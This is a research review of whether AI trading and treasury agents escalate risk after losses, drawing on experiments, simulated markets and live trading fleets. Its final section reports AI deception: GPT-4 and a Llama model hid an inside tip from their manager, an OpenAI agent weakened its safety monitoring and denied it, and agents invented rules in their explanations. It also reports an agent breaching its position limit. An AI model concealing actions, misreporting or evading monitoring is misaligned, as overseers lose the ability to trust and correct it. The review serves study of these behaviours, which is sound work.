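The six models that Lee and colleagues tested were small or already old by 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of their slot machine experiment on that year's leading models. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of gambles and is mixed.

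Newer models are better at turning down a single bad bet. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a gamble and a certain outcome. When the gamble was worth less on average than the certain outcome, GPT-4o-mini took it 54% of the time, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 did so at most 10% of the time. A model that refuses losing bets would stop playing the slot machine early. But newer models aren't always more cautious. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4, when the choices concerned losses. Neither result shows how a model changes its stakes after losing.

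Poker is a slightly closer test of loss-chasing. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which six recent models played Texas Hold'em and the researchers cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100. Most models then entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 kept entering hands fairly often but raised less with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. None showed the desperation that a loss-chaser might. However, the researchers assigned the small stacks and the models saw only the current state of the game, so a model with 100 chips had no information that it had ever had more, and therefore no loss to chase.

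Long tasks are a harder test because the agent has a record of how it fell behind. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models bet on a full season of English Premier League football, using historical odds and results. Each agent built its own forecasting software and had to place at least one bet, of a penny or more, on every matchday. A human specialist made a 5% profit on the same task, so a profit was possible. All five models lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy, but none of those were by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

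Some of the agents responded to losses by becoming more careful. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after several drawdowns. In another run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and made penny bets for most of the season.

Other runs look more like loss-chasing. In one, GLM-5 more than doubled its money, then backed underdogs for the last fifteen matchdays and finished 30% below where it had started. In another, Kimi K2.5 ignored its own calculation of the right stake and put everything on its final bet. Kimi had been among the models that almost always refused a single bad gamble, so a model that judges one bet well may not keep doing so over a whole season.

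Grady and colleagues didn't measure how stakes changed after wins and losses, so these runs are only suggestive evidence of loss-chasing. In another run, Kimi staked 98% of its money on one match because of a garbled software command, not to recover losses. Its account was above its starting balance at the time.

More often, the agents failed to adapt. Seven of the 25 runs never updated their forecasts after the first version, despite receiving new results after every matchday. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three accurate critiques of its own errors but never corrected the forecasting model behind them.

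## Experiments with investment decisions and simulated markets

Investing more in a struggling business may be the right decision, whereas every further bet on a slot machine that loses money on average is a mistake. Psychologists who study escalation of commitment therefore show people the same figures and vary whether they or someone else made the original choice.

### More money for a failing division

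Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran Barry Staw's classic 1976 investment experiment on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. In half of the runs, it chose which of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products, would get $10 million of research money. In the other half, a predecessor had already chosen. The model then learned how the chosen division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two.

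The table shows how much of the $20 million went, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first choice | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

People in Staw's experiment gave the most money to a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had failed. o4-mini gave the least in that situation, and in 500 runs it never gave more than $8 million. The prompt had warned the model that its job depended on sound judgement, which may be why it gave slightly less after its own choice failed than after a predecessor's did.

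These results fit a model that puts money wherever recent results are best. That prevents escalation here, but it would also underfund a good business after a bad spell. The scenario is also famous, and the researchers kept details such as its 1967 and 1972 dates, so o4-mini's training data may have included both the scenario and its lesson.

o4-mini also resisted escalation by someone else. In 500 runs as adviser to a finance chief who had made the first investment, it never supported a plan to reinvest in the failing division. The other adviser results are harder to interpret. After a division had done well, the model reportedly supported reinvesting in it only 5.6% of the time and moving to the other division 85.8% of the time, the reverse of what it did with its own budget.

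An earlier, broader test also found little escalation, at least in GPT-4o. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) scored 20 models on 30 biases on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate.

### Two models deciding together

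Barkett and colleagues then had two agents exchange three rounds of messages about a failing investment. In some runs one agent decided and the other advised it, and in the rest they decided jointly as peers. The paper reports escalation in 115 of 249 runs with an adviser (46.2%) and 249 of 251 runs with peers (99.2%).

This would matter a great deal for trading systems in which several models debate each order. But the paper doesn't define escalation for this experiment or report how much money the failing division received. Its results table has a column for the average share given to Consumer Products, but the entries for the two groups, 0.462 and 0.992, just repeat the escalation rates. If they were real averages, the figure for all 500 runs would be 0.728, but the paper gives 0.487.

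The paper's other figures rule out the possibility that "escalation" meant giving Consumer Products more than half of the money. The amounts given to the two divisions differed by $12.70 million on average, yet Consumer Products received just under half of all the money. It must therefore have received the smaller amount in at least 33% of runs, but only 27.2% of runs counted as not escalating.

More likely, the researchers counted a run as escalation if most of the money went to the division the agents had chosen first. If the agents had chosen each division about equally often, the average share for Consumer Products would be close to half regardless of the escalation rate. On this definition, o4-mini never escalated when it acted alone, so even a rate of 46.2% with an adviser would be a big change.

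Recomputing the significance test from the paper's counts gives the same result, so the gap between the two groups isn't an arithmetic error. It's unclear what the gap means, because the peers might have given the failing division $11 million or all $20 million, and there seems to be no replication that would settle it. The 99.2% figure is a good reason to test groups of agents separately from single agents, but it's a poor estimate of how often such groups would escalate.

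### A persona with something to lose

The last of the four experiments did produce escalation in a single model. The prompt described a finance executive who had championed one division for more than 20 years while it declined and a rival division gained ground. The executive's stock options depended on the failing division. The executive was also going through a divorce, paying for a child's college education and afraid of losing the job. Across 2,000 runs, o4-mini gave the failing division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

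The persona makes it hard to attribute this result to escalation of commitment. Someone whose options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, regardless of how much they have already spent on it. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split rather than with a prompt that left out the options or the personal troubles, so the comparison can't show which details mattered.

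Many of the answers were also identical. The paper's quartiles imply that at least a quarter of the runs gave the division exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter gave it exactly 83.60%. The 2,000 runs therefore provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent answers would.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

A simulated market lets researchers observe many decisions instead of one. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui ran simulated markets with agents built on fourteen models. Most markets had 20 agents running on the same model, and others had 24 agents split between two models.

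Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and could trade for 20 periods. Each period, cash earned 5% interest and a share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 (0.7 on average). The experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. Since 14 units of cash also earned 0.7 in interest each period, a share was worth 14 throughout, and the experimenters stated this in the prompt.

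To measure the disposition effect, the researchers counted an agent as a net seller in a period if it offered to sell more shares than it offered to buy, and as having a paper gain if the last price was above its average purchase price. After controlling for differences between agents, periods and simulations, they found that agents were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when they had a paper gain than when they didn't.

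Agents might simply be selling because they expect the price to fall. Ouyang and Sui could check this because every agent also had to forecast prices. After accounting for the forecasts, they still found a difference of 3.3 points.

This effect is small, though the researchers call it pronounced, and the forecasts may not rule out every rational explanation. The researchers set the purchase price of the original four shares at 14, their true value. For an agent that had bought no more shares, a paper gain therefore meant that the shares were overpriced and that selling them was the right decision. The regressions don't control for whether the price was above 14.

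The paper also reports that the bias appears in all the models, but the published regression pools their data. In markets run by DeepSeek V3 alone, the price hardly ever left 14, so the agents had almost no gains or losses to react to. Malberg and colleagues used one-off management scenarios instead of a market and found a strongly negative disposition effect on average across their 20 models.

The agents also expected recent price moves to continue, and they traded on their forecasts. This works against loss-chasing, because after a fall an agent expects a further fall and becomes less likely to buy.

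### Why keeping a loser is not raising the stake

One of these agents starts with 100 in cash and four shares worth 56 in total, so shares make up 36% of its wealth. If the share price then falls from 14 to 10, the agent's wealth falls to 140.

| What the agent does next | Shares held | Part of wealth in shares | Loss if the price falls by another 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its four shares | 4 | 29% | 8 |
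| Buys four more | 8 | 57% | 16 |

After a price fall, an agent that holds its position has less of its wealth at risk than before, while one that buys four more units has doubled the amount it will lose if the price keeps falling. Ouyang and Sui's measure can't distinguish between them, because neither is a net seller.

Holding a losing position is more dangerous with borrowed money, because leverage rises as the price falls, even without further trades. But these markets didn't allow borrowing or bets on a falling price. At worst, an agent could put all its cash into shares, so the experiment couldn't have produced anything like Leeson's last two months at Barings.

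### Buying more after a fall

*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether models add to a losing position. The researchers told a model that it had bought 10 shares at 300 and had 30,000 in cash. They then showed it a new price and asked for an order, repeating each situation 100 times.

| Current price | GPT-4o buys | Llama 3.1 8B buys | Qwen-2.5 7B buys |
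|---|---|---|---|
| Above 300, but down from a higher peak | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| Below 300, at its lowest point so far | 90 | 74 | 93 |
| Below 300, but up from a lower point | 87 | 65 | 80 |

All three models usually bought more when they had a paper loss and sold when they had a paper gain. However, the answer format allowed only buying or selling, so the models could not keep their shares and wait.

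The prompt also asked the model to keep its portfolio balanced. That could explain why it bought after a fall, when the shares were less than a tenth of the account, but not why it sold after a rise, when they were still a small part of it. A simple habit of buying low and selling high would explain both. The researchers didn't test whether the loss itself mattered, which they could have done by showing the same prices to a model that owned no shares. They also counted only the direction of the orders, not their size.

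The price history affected how often Qwen bought, even when the loss was the same. For example, a price of 240 was the lowest so far in one version of the test, but in the other the price had already fallen to 192 and partly recovered. Qwen bought 93 times in the first version and 80 in the second. GPT-4o's purchases fell from 90 to 87, a difference that could easily be chance.

The pattern reversed when the models held a gain. Showing that the price had fallen from a higher peak raised GPT-4o's purchases from 3 to 15 but hardly affected Qwen's. Models differ in which past price they use as a reference point, and that choice can depend on which prices the prompt lists.

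Buying after price falls didn't escalate when a model traded repeatedly. Hashimoto and colleagues also put agents based on Llama 3.1 8B into a simulated market with 1,000 traders for 500 simulated days. In one run with five such agents, shares stayed between 11% and 48% of their wealth almost all the time. But a fixed rule set the size of every order, so these agents couldn't raise their stakes in the way that proved damaging on the slot machine.

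### How much comes from the wording

Prompts can make a model more likely to stick with its strategy after bad results. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, had 32 agents trade five US stocks at real 2024 daily prices. Some agents traded on price patterns and others on company accounts, and each could switch styles every ten trading days. The prompts gave half the agents a loss-averse personality.

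The researchers repeated the simulation with four models, and in all of them the loss-averse agents were more inclined to keep their style when results got worse. In a random pairing of one agent from each group, the loss-averse agent has the higher score 76% to 84% of the time, depending on the model.

Other personality prompts worked less well. Telling agents to follow the crowd had a clear effect only on Qwen, and telling them to be sensitive to the other style's earnings had a clear effect only on GPT-4o-mini. A prompt about mispriced shares had no reliable effect on any of the four models.

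When Li and colleagues removed the personalities and split the agents at random, the difference disappeared, which supports the view that the prompt caused it. This doesn't show that the models lack loss aversion without such a prompt, because two random groups would look alike even if every agent kept its style after losses.

The score is also a loose measure of losses. It treats any drop in return from one ten-day period to the next as a bad result, even a drop from a 3% gain to a 1% gain. And an agent that keeps its trading style may still be cutting its positions.

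Ouyang and Sui tested prompts that encouraged or discouraged 20 habits of thought. The reported figure was 22.28 when agents were told to chase price trends and 15.44 when they were told not to, compared with a benchmark of 16.96. These figures appear to be average market prices, because the results table gives the same benchmark for every habit, although the paper's text describes them as changes in the habits themselves.

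The prompts about the disposition effect made no significant difference in either direction. Encouraging loss aversion brought the figure down to 14.09, almost the true value of a share, so a habit that harms an individual trader can evidently help stabilize a market. But the market price doesn't show how agents treated their own losing positions, so these results don't establish that a prompt can stop an agent from holding on to them.

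Prompts meant to reduce bias can also lower accuracy. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such prompts on three models. They worked well against the tendency to pick the first option in a list, but they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgement questions, which included sunk costs. Those questions also covered three other biases, so the effect on sunk-cost questions may differ from the average. Still, someone who adds "ignore past losses" to an agent's instructions should check that it helps.

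Newer models can trade sensibly through a fall in value if the prompt tells them what the asset is worth. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) ran markets with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of Gemini 2.0. The true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the market commentary was neutral, every order the models placed pushed the price towards the true value. So after the drop, while the price was still above 90, agents that had bought on the way up to 120 sold or did nothing instead of buying more.

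The researchers then added eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. Ross and colleagues studied market stability and didn't measure how agents responded to their own losses. But a trader in a real market never sees the true value and has to rely on this kind of commentary to decide whether a losing position is worth holding.

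### Models as cash managers

No published experiment seems to test whether a treasury agent takes more risk after losing money. In work for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and Desai gave OpenAI's o3 payment scenarios in which cash was short, but no earlier loss had caused the shortage, and the model had no past decision to justify.

In one scenario, o3 set aside less money at the start of the day because incoming payments were likely. This is ordinary cash management, and it saves the cost of idle funds. It would be more worrying if the expected money depended on a losing hedge recovering, but the researchers didn't test that.

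Scaling up the payments or changing the probabilities did not change the model's advice, but the advice became slightly less consistent as the scenarios grew more complicated. In a longer questionnaire, an agent based on a newer OpenAI model referred possible anomalies to a human.

*AgentBank* (2026) examines the liquidity freeze of April 2026. It uses past data from lending pools to estimate how large a reserve should back AI agents' payment wallets and how fast automated depositors could drain it. It does not examine what a model would decide as the reserve ran down.

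Han and colleagues' simulated lending company is closer, because it can run out of cash over many months, but the failed run they describe in detail involved neglect rather than larger bets. None of these experiments has the agent answer a margin call.

Researchers could test for loss-chasing directly with only a small change to the existing scenarios. They could tell one agent that cash is low because its own hedge failed and another that cash has always been low, then offer both the same risky way to raise more. Any difference between their choices would come from the loss.

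## What AI agents have done with live money

A log of every order an agent placed, with its account balance at the time, would show directly whether it took more risk after losing money. Companies that run trading agents keep such logs but publish little of them. The largest published record comes from DX Research Group. Barton and colleagues described the group's two fleets of agents in September 2026.

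### The two fleets

In the first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, customers deposited ether, a cryptocurrency, in 3,505 vaults, each with its own agent. The agents traded 12 memecoins, joke tokens with no business behind them, and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade. About every five minutes, each agent chose to buy, sell or do nothing. Customers set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for risk, trade size, trading frequency, holding style and diversification. They could also add a written strategy, but they could not choose individual trades.

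The second fleet, DXAP, kept the sliders and written strategies but traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price, never expire and allow leverage. Its agents ran at intervals of 15 minutes to four hours, or when a condition they had set was met. Each position had its own margin, and an agent lost only that margin if the position was liquidated.

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
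| Period | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 8 June to 15 August 2026, and continuing |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500–599 in all, 91–117 active at once |
| Money | Real ether | Mostly paper accounts of $10,000 |
| Assets | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Borrowing | None | Median leverage setting of 5.0 |
| Model | Qwen3-235B for every agent | Mostly Qwen3.7-plus |
| Result | Median vault kept about 49% of its money; 16% made a profit | Loss of $217,000 by 26 July |

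The fleet with real money therefore couldn't borrow. DXAP's agents could, but only six of its users traded with their own funds, in positions of $14 to $2,000. The paper accounts used live prices, but under easier conditions than real trading. The simulator filled every order at exactly the quoted price, left out the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other, and liquidated losing positions later than the real exchange would have.

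All seven authors work for the laboratory, which built both systems and holds the logs. Their main conclusion, that the software around the model matters more than the model, suits a company that builds such software. It also puts much of the blame for losses on settings that customers chose. But they acknowledge that neither fleet could predict prices, and they retracted three of their earlier findings. Outsiders can check the first fleet's trades on a public blockchain but have only summary figures for the second.

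### Leverage followed the settings

In DXAP, each step up on the owner's risk slider raised leverage by 0.425 on average, so moving from the lowest setting to the highest added about 1.7. When owners specified a leverage in their written strategy, agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Barton and colleagues found that market conditions, the type of prompt, and the agent's recent profit or loss had no comparable effect on position size.

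This is the most direct evidence in the record on whether agents chase losses, and it suggests that they don't. Raising leverage by 0.4 after a typical loss would have had the same effect as a full step on the slider. On average, agents did not raise it by anything close to that amount.

The agents didn't use less leverage in volatile markets either. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by the asset's price volatility over the previous 24 hours. Median leverage was 5.0 in every group, although prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest. At that leverage, a typical hourly price move gained or lost about 1.5% of the margin in the calmest group and 8.8% in the most volatile. Agents also took bigger positions in volatile markets, with a median of $5,000 versus $3,500 in calm ones. From the calmest group to the most volatile, the median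 return fell from −0.11% to −0.98% and the liquidation rate rose from 0.7% to 4.3%.

Losses like these can occur without loss-chasing. An agent that always uses 5x leverage will lose more when the market becomes more volatile, even if its behaviour hasn't changed. An owner who saw only the growing losses could easily conclude that the agent had started to gamble.

### Where the liquidations happened

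Liquidations ended 205 of the 6,400 positions and caused 74% of the gross losses. Agents that combined a momentum strategy (buying what has been rising) with the maximum trading frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the liquidations, or 62%. Roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of other agents' positions. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

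Owners usually choose a strategy and a frequency before the agent has lost anything, so if those choices predict liquidations this well, much of the risk was there from the start. If all the agents had chased losses, the liquidations would have been spread more widely, because losses were common. In one week in August, only 15% of active agents made a profit, compared with 53% of ordinary Hyperliquid traders in a comparison sample.

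The agents' choice of trades also doesn't look like doubling down, which would mean buying after prices fall. DXAP agents picked assets that had risen by more than 0.75% in the past hour about 2.5 times as often as chance would predict. They didn't sell their winners early either. 43% of positions were up by at least 3% at some point within a day, and almost half of those closed at a loss.

In the first fleet, few vaults held on to losing tokens. Of the 908 vaults that bought on launch day, 826 had sold their tokens by the time the researchers checked. Of the 82 that still held them, 89% were at a loss. Barton and colleagues saw an extreme case of selling while testing the system before launch. When the game eliminated one token, its price crashed and the test agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, even though holders were due compensation. The agents had misread the rules and sold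 in a panic, which is the opposite of loss-chasing but just as costly.

### What the record leaves open

Barton and colleagues do not report a test that compares the same agent's stake after losses with its stake after gains. They also give no estimate to support their remark about recent profit and loss, so a weaker effect could still exist. That effect may also be hard to see in the leverage setting, because median leverage stayed at 5.0 while position sizes in dollars varied.

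Lasting differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage. The other 40% came from the same agents changing their leverage over time, possibly in response to losses in some cases. As with the investment funds, a few agents can chase losses without it showing in the average.

In the configuration with most of the liquidations, agents traded as often as possible, which also gave them the most chances to bet again after a loss. The 128 liquidations involved at most 70 agents, so at least 58 were an agent's second or later liquidation. If those agents took bigger positions after their first liquidation, that would be good evidence of loss-chasing. The laboratory can check this in its logs.

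If some owners turned up the risk slider after a bad week, the analysis would attribute the resulting leverage to the settings, when it came from a person chasing losses. The laboratory records every change of settings, so it could also check for this.

Nearly all the agents in both fleets ran on Qwen models. Models differed greatly in the gambling experiments, so a fleet built on another model might behave differently.

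### Four agents tested after losses

One company has tested what its agents do after losing, and it reports no escalation. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied four agents run by their employer, Hygentra, which offers trading agents to retail investors and brokers. The agents closed 2,627 positions between February and August 2026, almost all in cryptocurrencies. Of these, 483 were real orders and the rest were simulated at live prices. People wrote the strategies and risk rules, and the model chose the asset, the direction, the stop-loss and the profit target.

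The first test compared how far away the agents set their stop-losses after a win, after one loss and after two losses in a row. For three agents, the median distance never changed. The fourth set its stops slightly closer after losing, at 1.0% instead of 1.25%.

But the money at risk depends on the size of the position as well as the distance to the stop. A 1% stop risks $10 on a $1,000 position and $80 on an $8,000 position. The size was missing from about 89% of the records, so an agent that doubled its stake after every loss would have passed this test. The stops also barely varied under any conditions, which suggests they came from the written rules more than from fresh decisions.

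In the second test, Naja and colleagues checked whether the agents traded more often after losing. They compared the share of trades that followed a loss with the share of all trades that lost money. For all four agents, the two figures were within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

The test could hardly have come out any other way. If an agent holds one position at a time, each completed trade except the last is followed by exactly one new trade, so the share of trades that follow a loss must be almost the same as the share that lose. An agent that waited a day after every win and one minute after every loss would pass. Hygentra's agents could hold up to five positions at once, which leaves some room for a difference, but the time until the next trade would have been a much better measure.

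The agents also held winning trades longer than losing ones, the reverse of the disposition effect. For the busiest agent, the typical winner lasted 4.6 hours and the typical loser 2.2 hours. The researchers note that this matches the exit setup, in which stop-losses closed losing trades automatically and other orders let winners run. The result shows that the exit rules worked, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do without them.

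One agent broke its limit of five open positions, reaching seven and staying above five for 28 days. The study doesn't compare the breach with the agent's results, so it is unclear whether losses came first. The agent went on to be the most profitable of the four.

Hygentra itself also added exposure that the limit didn't catch. From May, each agent traded in two parallel runs, and the limit applied to each run separately. In 31% of cases, the second run opened a position that the first already held.

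### Alpha Arena

Six models each traded $10,000 of real money in Nof1's Alpha Arena from 18 October to 3 November 2025. The models chose their own leverage, up to 20x according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the contest. They could open, hold or close a position but not add to one, so a model couldn't buy more of a losing position, but it could close the position and open a larger one. Each model received information showing whether it was behind, but no record of its earlier trades.

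The organiser, Nof1, influenced how much risk the models took. In trial runs, the models made many small trades and fees consumed the gains, so Nof1 introduced leverage and encouraged fewer, larger positions.

Published reports give different final balances. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives each model's profit or loss, from which the balances can be calculated. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) lists balances that it attributes to Nof1's founder.

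| Model | Final balance from Benzinga | Final balance from ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

GPT-5's final balance was more likely $3,733 than $4,126. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports the organisers' result for GPT-5 as a loss of more than 62%, which matches only the lower figure. Nof1's own article on the season appeared before the season ended and gives no final balances.

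Claude's balance is less certain. Sina gives a loss of 30.81%, which matches Benzinga's figure to the dollar, but Sina was writing a year later and may have used the same source. ForkLog says the contest's website showed even worse results than ForkLog's own list, which would count against the higher balance. On either account, Claude lost between 30% and 50% of its money.

Final balances don't show whether a model chased its losses. Finding out would require comparing each model's positions before and after its losses, and none of the published reports does this. The data exist, since according to Sina, most trading accounts went from profit to loss when the market turned, around 22 October, and anyone can look up the trades on the exchange. Sina also says that Nof1 tracks the tendency to add to losing positions, but gives no figures for it.

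Interim results show only how sharply the accounts moved. According to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, at one point before the end GPT-5 was down 75% and DeepSeek was up 46%. If those figures are right, GPT-5 then gained about 49% on its remaining $2,500, while DeepSeek lost 28% from that level. A gain of 49% in so short a time suggests that GPT-5's positions were large relative to its account. But it might have been using the same leverage since the first day, in which case it wasn't escalating.

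The contest also had only one account per model, and luck has a large effect over 17 days. Nof1 saw the rankings change from one run to another. Barton and colleagues measured luck more directly by running identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, the first agent lost $88 and the second made $21. If a single Alpha Arena account had doubled its stakes after losses, repeated runs of the same model would be needed to tell whether that was the model's habit or a coincidence.

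### Later contests

A second round, Season 1.5, began on 20 November 2025, with eight models trading tokens that track US technology shares. Each model had four accounts of $10,000, each with different rules. One set required strict stop-losses, and another let the models see their rivals' balances and ranks. By Sina's count, only 6 accounts made money, and the 32 accounts together lost about a third of their value.

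The accounts whose agents could see their rank are the most relevant to loss-chasing, because an agent that wants to win a contest has a reason to gamble when it is behind. In this group, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and gained 34.6%, while Qwen made 1,418 trades. Sina notes that the contest can't show whether Grok traded so little because of the rankings or because of the market. Each model also had only one account under each set of rules.

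Reports differ on the fourth set of rules, called Max Leverage. Sina writes that it lifted the limit on leverage. According to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, it required leverage of 20 on Nasdaq index trades and 10 on all others. If the student is right, the models didn't choose their leverage, so it doesn't show how they responded to losses. They could still have changed the size or number of their trades.

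ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that across a series of such contests, most systems lost money and traded too much. Trading more after a loss is one way of chasing it, but the total number of trades doesn't distinguish an agent that does this from one that trades too much all the time and just pays too many fees. As of late November 2026, Nof1 had not started its second full season.

For *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events such as sports results, the weather and political decisions. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received its recent results and a summary of patterns in its wins and losses. After 57 days, each had lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money.

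None of these accounts came close to ruin, but the rules made that difficult. The models could not borrow, and they could put no more than 15% of an account's value into one market. For the worst performer, that limit fell from $1,500 at the start to about $1,040 at the end as its account shrank. A model could still have chased losses by raising small stakes to the maximum, or by staking the maximum in more markets at once. The returns alone don't show whether any of them did.

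### Crypto treasuries attributed to agents

Several crypto projects present an AI agent as the manager of pooled money, and they are the closest public counterpart to a corporate treasury agent. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) surveyed ten prominent projects and found that only three actively traded pooled funds, one of them Alpha Arena. It also analysed 11 treasuries with public wallets.

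Even when a wallet was public, the researchers couldn't verify whether a model or a person was deciding on the trades, because the blockchain records only the transactions. Developers of the two main software frameworks told them that truly autonomous trading was rare. If one of these treasuries had doubled down, a person might well have made that decision.

The analysis also relied on daily balances, which are a poor guide to escalation. A treasury's holding of a token can grow while the price falls because the treasury bought more, because the token's creators gave it some, or because the project moved tokens from another wallet. Purchases and sales on the same day also cancel out in the balance.

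The treasury of ai16z, a project built around a trading agent, fell from a peak of $23 million to $139,000 by 30 November 2025, a drop of more than 99%. Yu and colleagues still calculate a large profit for it. Their method treats any tokens that leave the wallet as sold at that day's price, so money transferred elsewhere can count as a gain. Neither the balance nor the calculated profit is therefore enough to judge how well the treasury traded. They also don't show how much risk it took after a bad week, which the study didn't test.

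### Accidents that were not loss-chasing

Some agents have lost money, or taken on more risk, for reasons unrelated to earlier losses. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot that an OpenAI employee built and funded with $50,000. On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, it tried to send a small tip to a stranger and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by its own account. The transfer was a mistaken payment rather than a bet, and the bot had been well ahead by its own figures.

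Software faults can look like loss-chasing in a trading record. From 13 to 25 August 2026, a configuration change at Hygentra switched off the automatic stop-losses and profit targets, so positions that would normally have closed stayed open. Someone who saw only the trades might have thought the agents were refusing to accept losses. At DX Research Group, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders during one 48-hour period. In both cases, risk rose because software failed to place or carry out orders, regardless of the agents' earlier gains or losses.

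None of these records documents a deployed trading or treasury agent that raised its risk because it had lost money. This is only weak evidence that no agent has done so. Leeson's trades became public because a bank collapsed and two governments investigated, whereas an agent that ruins a small account is unlikely to attract an inquiry. Finder reviewed the terms of five platforms, including Robinhood and Coinbase, that now offer trading agents to the public, and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit the agents that customers connect to it. If one of those agents doubled its stakes until the account was empty, the owner would see a large loss, but probably nobody would check how the stakes had grown.

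## Whether an agent's reports and internal states reveal escalation

Leeson, Rusnak and Kerviel all lied to colleagues who asked about their trades. A language model can also give a false account of its trading. In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Scheurer and co-authors had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to perform. The model traded on an inside tip and left the tip out of its report to its manager, though the prompt had not told it to lie.

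*When Agents Collude* (2026) uses the same scenario with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. In one transcript, the model reasoned privately that it couldn't mention the tip, "to maintain plausible deniability". It then told the manager that it had found the opportunity through further analysis, and when the manager asked about the profit, it attributed it to luck. A single transcript doesn't show how often this happens, and in this scenario the agent hides the source of a profit rather than a loss. But the private reasoning mentioned the tip that the report left out, so an overseer who read both would have caught the omission.

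Outside such simulations, OpenAI said that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in October 2026.

### False reasons without an intent to conceal

A false report doesn't prove that an agent meant to hide anything. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips two coins. The first determines whether the program says it will trade on inside information, and the second determines whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the program says it will trade and keep quiet about it, although no part of the program aims to mislead anyone.

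Explanations that a model gives afterwards are especially unreliable. Suppose someone asks a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "done". With randomness switched off, every run is identical up to that point. If the person then switches randomness on and asks for the number, the answer can differ from run to run, so the model can't have settled on a number beforehand. Similarly, an agent asked on Friday why it doubled a position on Tuesday produces the explanation when asked, and may give a reason that played no part in the trade.

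In tests of DX Terminal Pro, the fleet that traded memecoins, agents invented trading rules and cited them under names such as "Rule A" and "Hierarchy rule #2". This looks like fabrication of this innocent kind, as the agents had nothing obvious to gain from it. The rules nearly disappeared once Barton and colleagues reworded the prompt, which suggests that the prompt had caused most of them. Even so, an owner who read explanations citing these rules would have been wrong about why the agent was selling.

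Shkolnikov separates concealment from plain error by comparing false denials with false confessions. A model that traded on a tip can protect its gains by denying it, but a model that didn't trade on one has nothing to gain by confessing. If a model tends to make false denials but not false confessions, the benefit of misleading the reader is probably part of the cause.

An overseer could adapt this test to escalation. Suppose 100 reports come from runs in which the agent raised its stakes and 100 from runs in which it didn't. If 20 reports in each group are wrong, the agent is careless. If the agent denies a real increase in 20 reports but claims a false one in only one, concealment is more likely.

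However, an agent that writes "risk is within normal limits" in every report out of habit would produce the same lopsided result. To rule that out, the overseer would also need runs in which the agent has no reason to hide the increase, for example because the manager has already approved it. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found false answers that only looked deceptive, and also found that what the reader already knows can affect how strongly a model favours a misleading answer.

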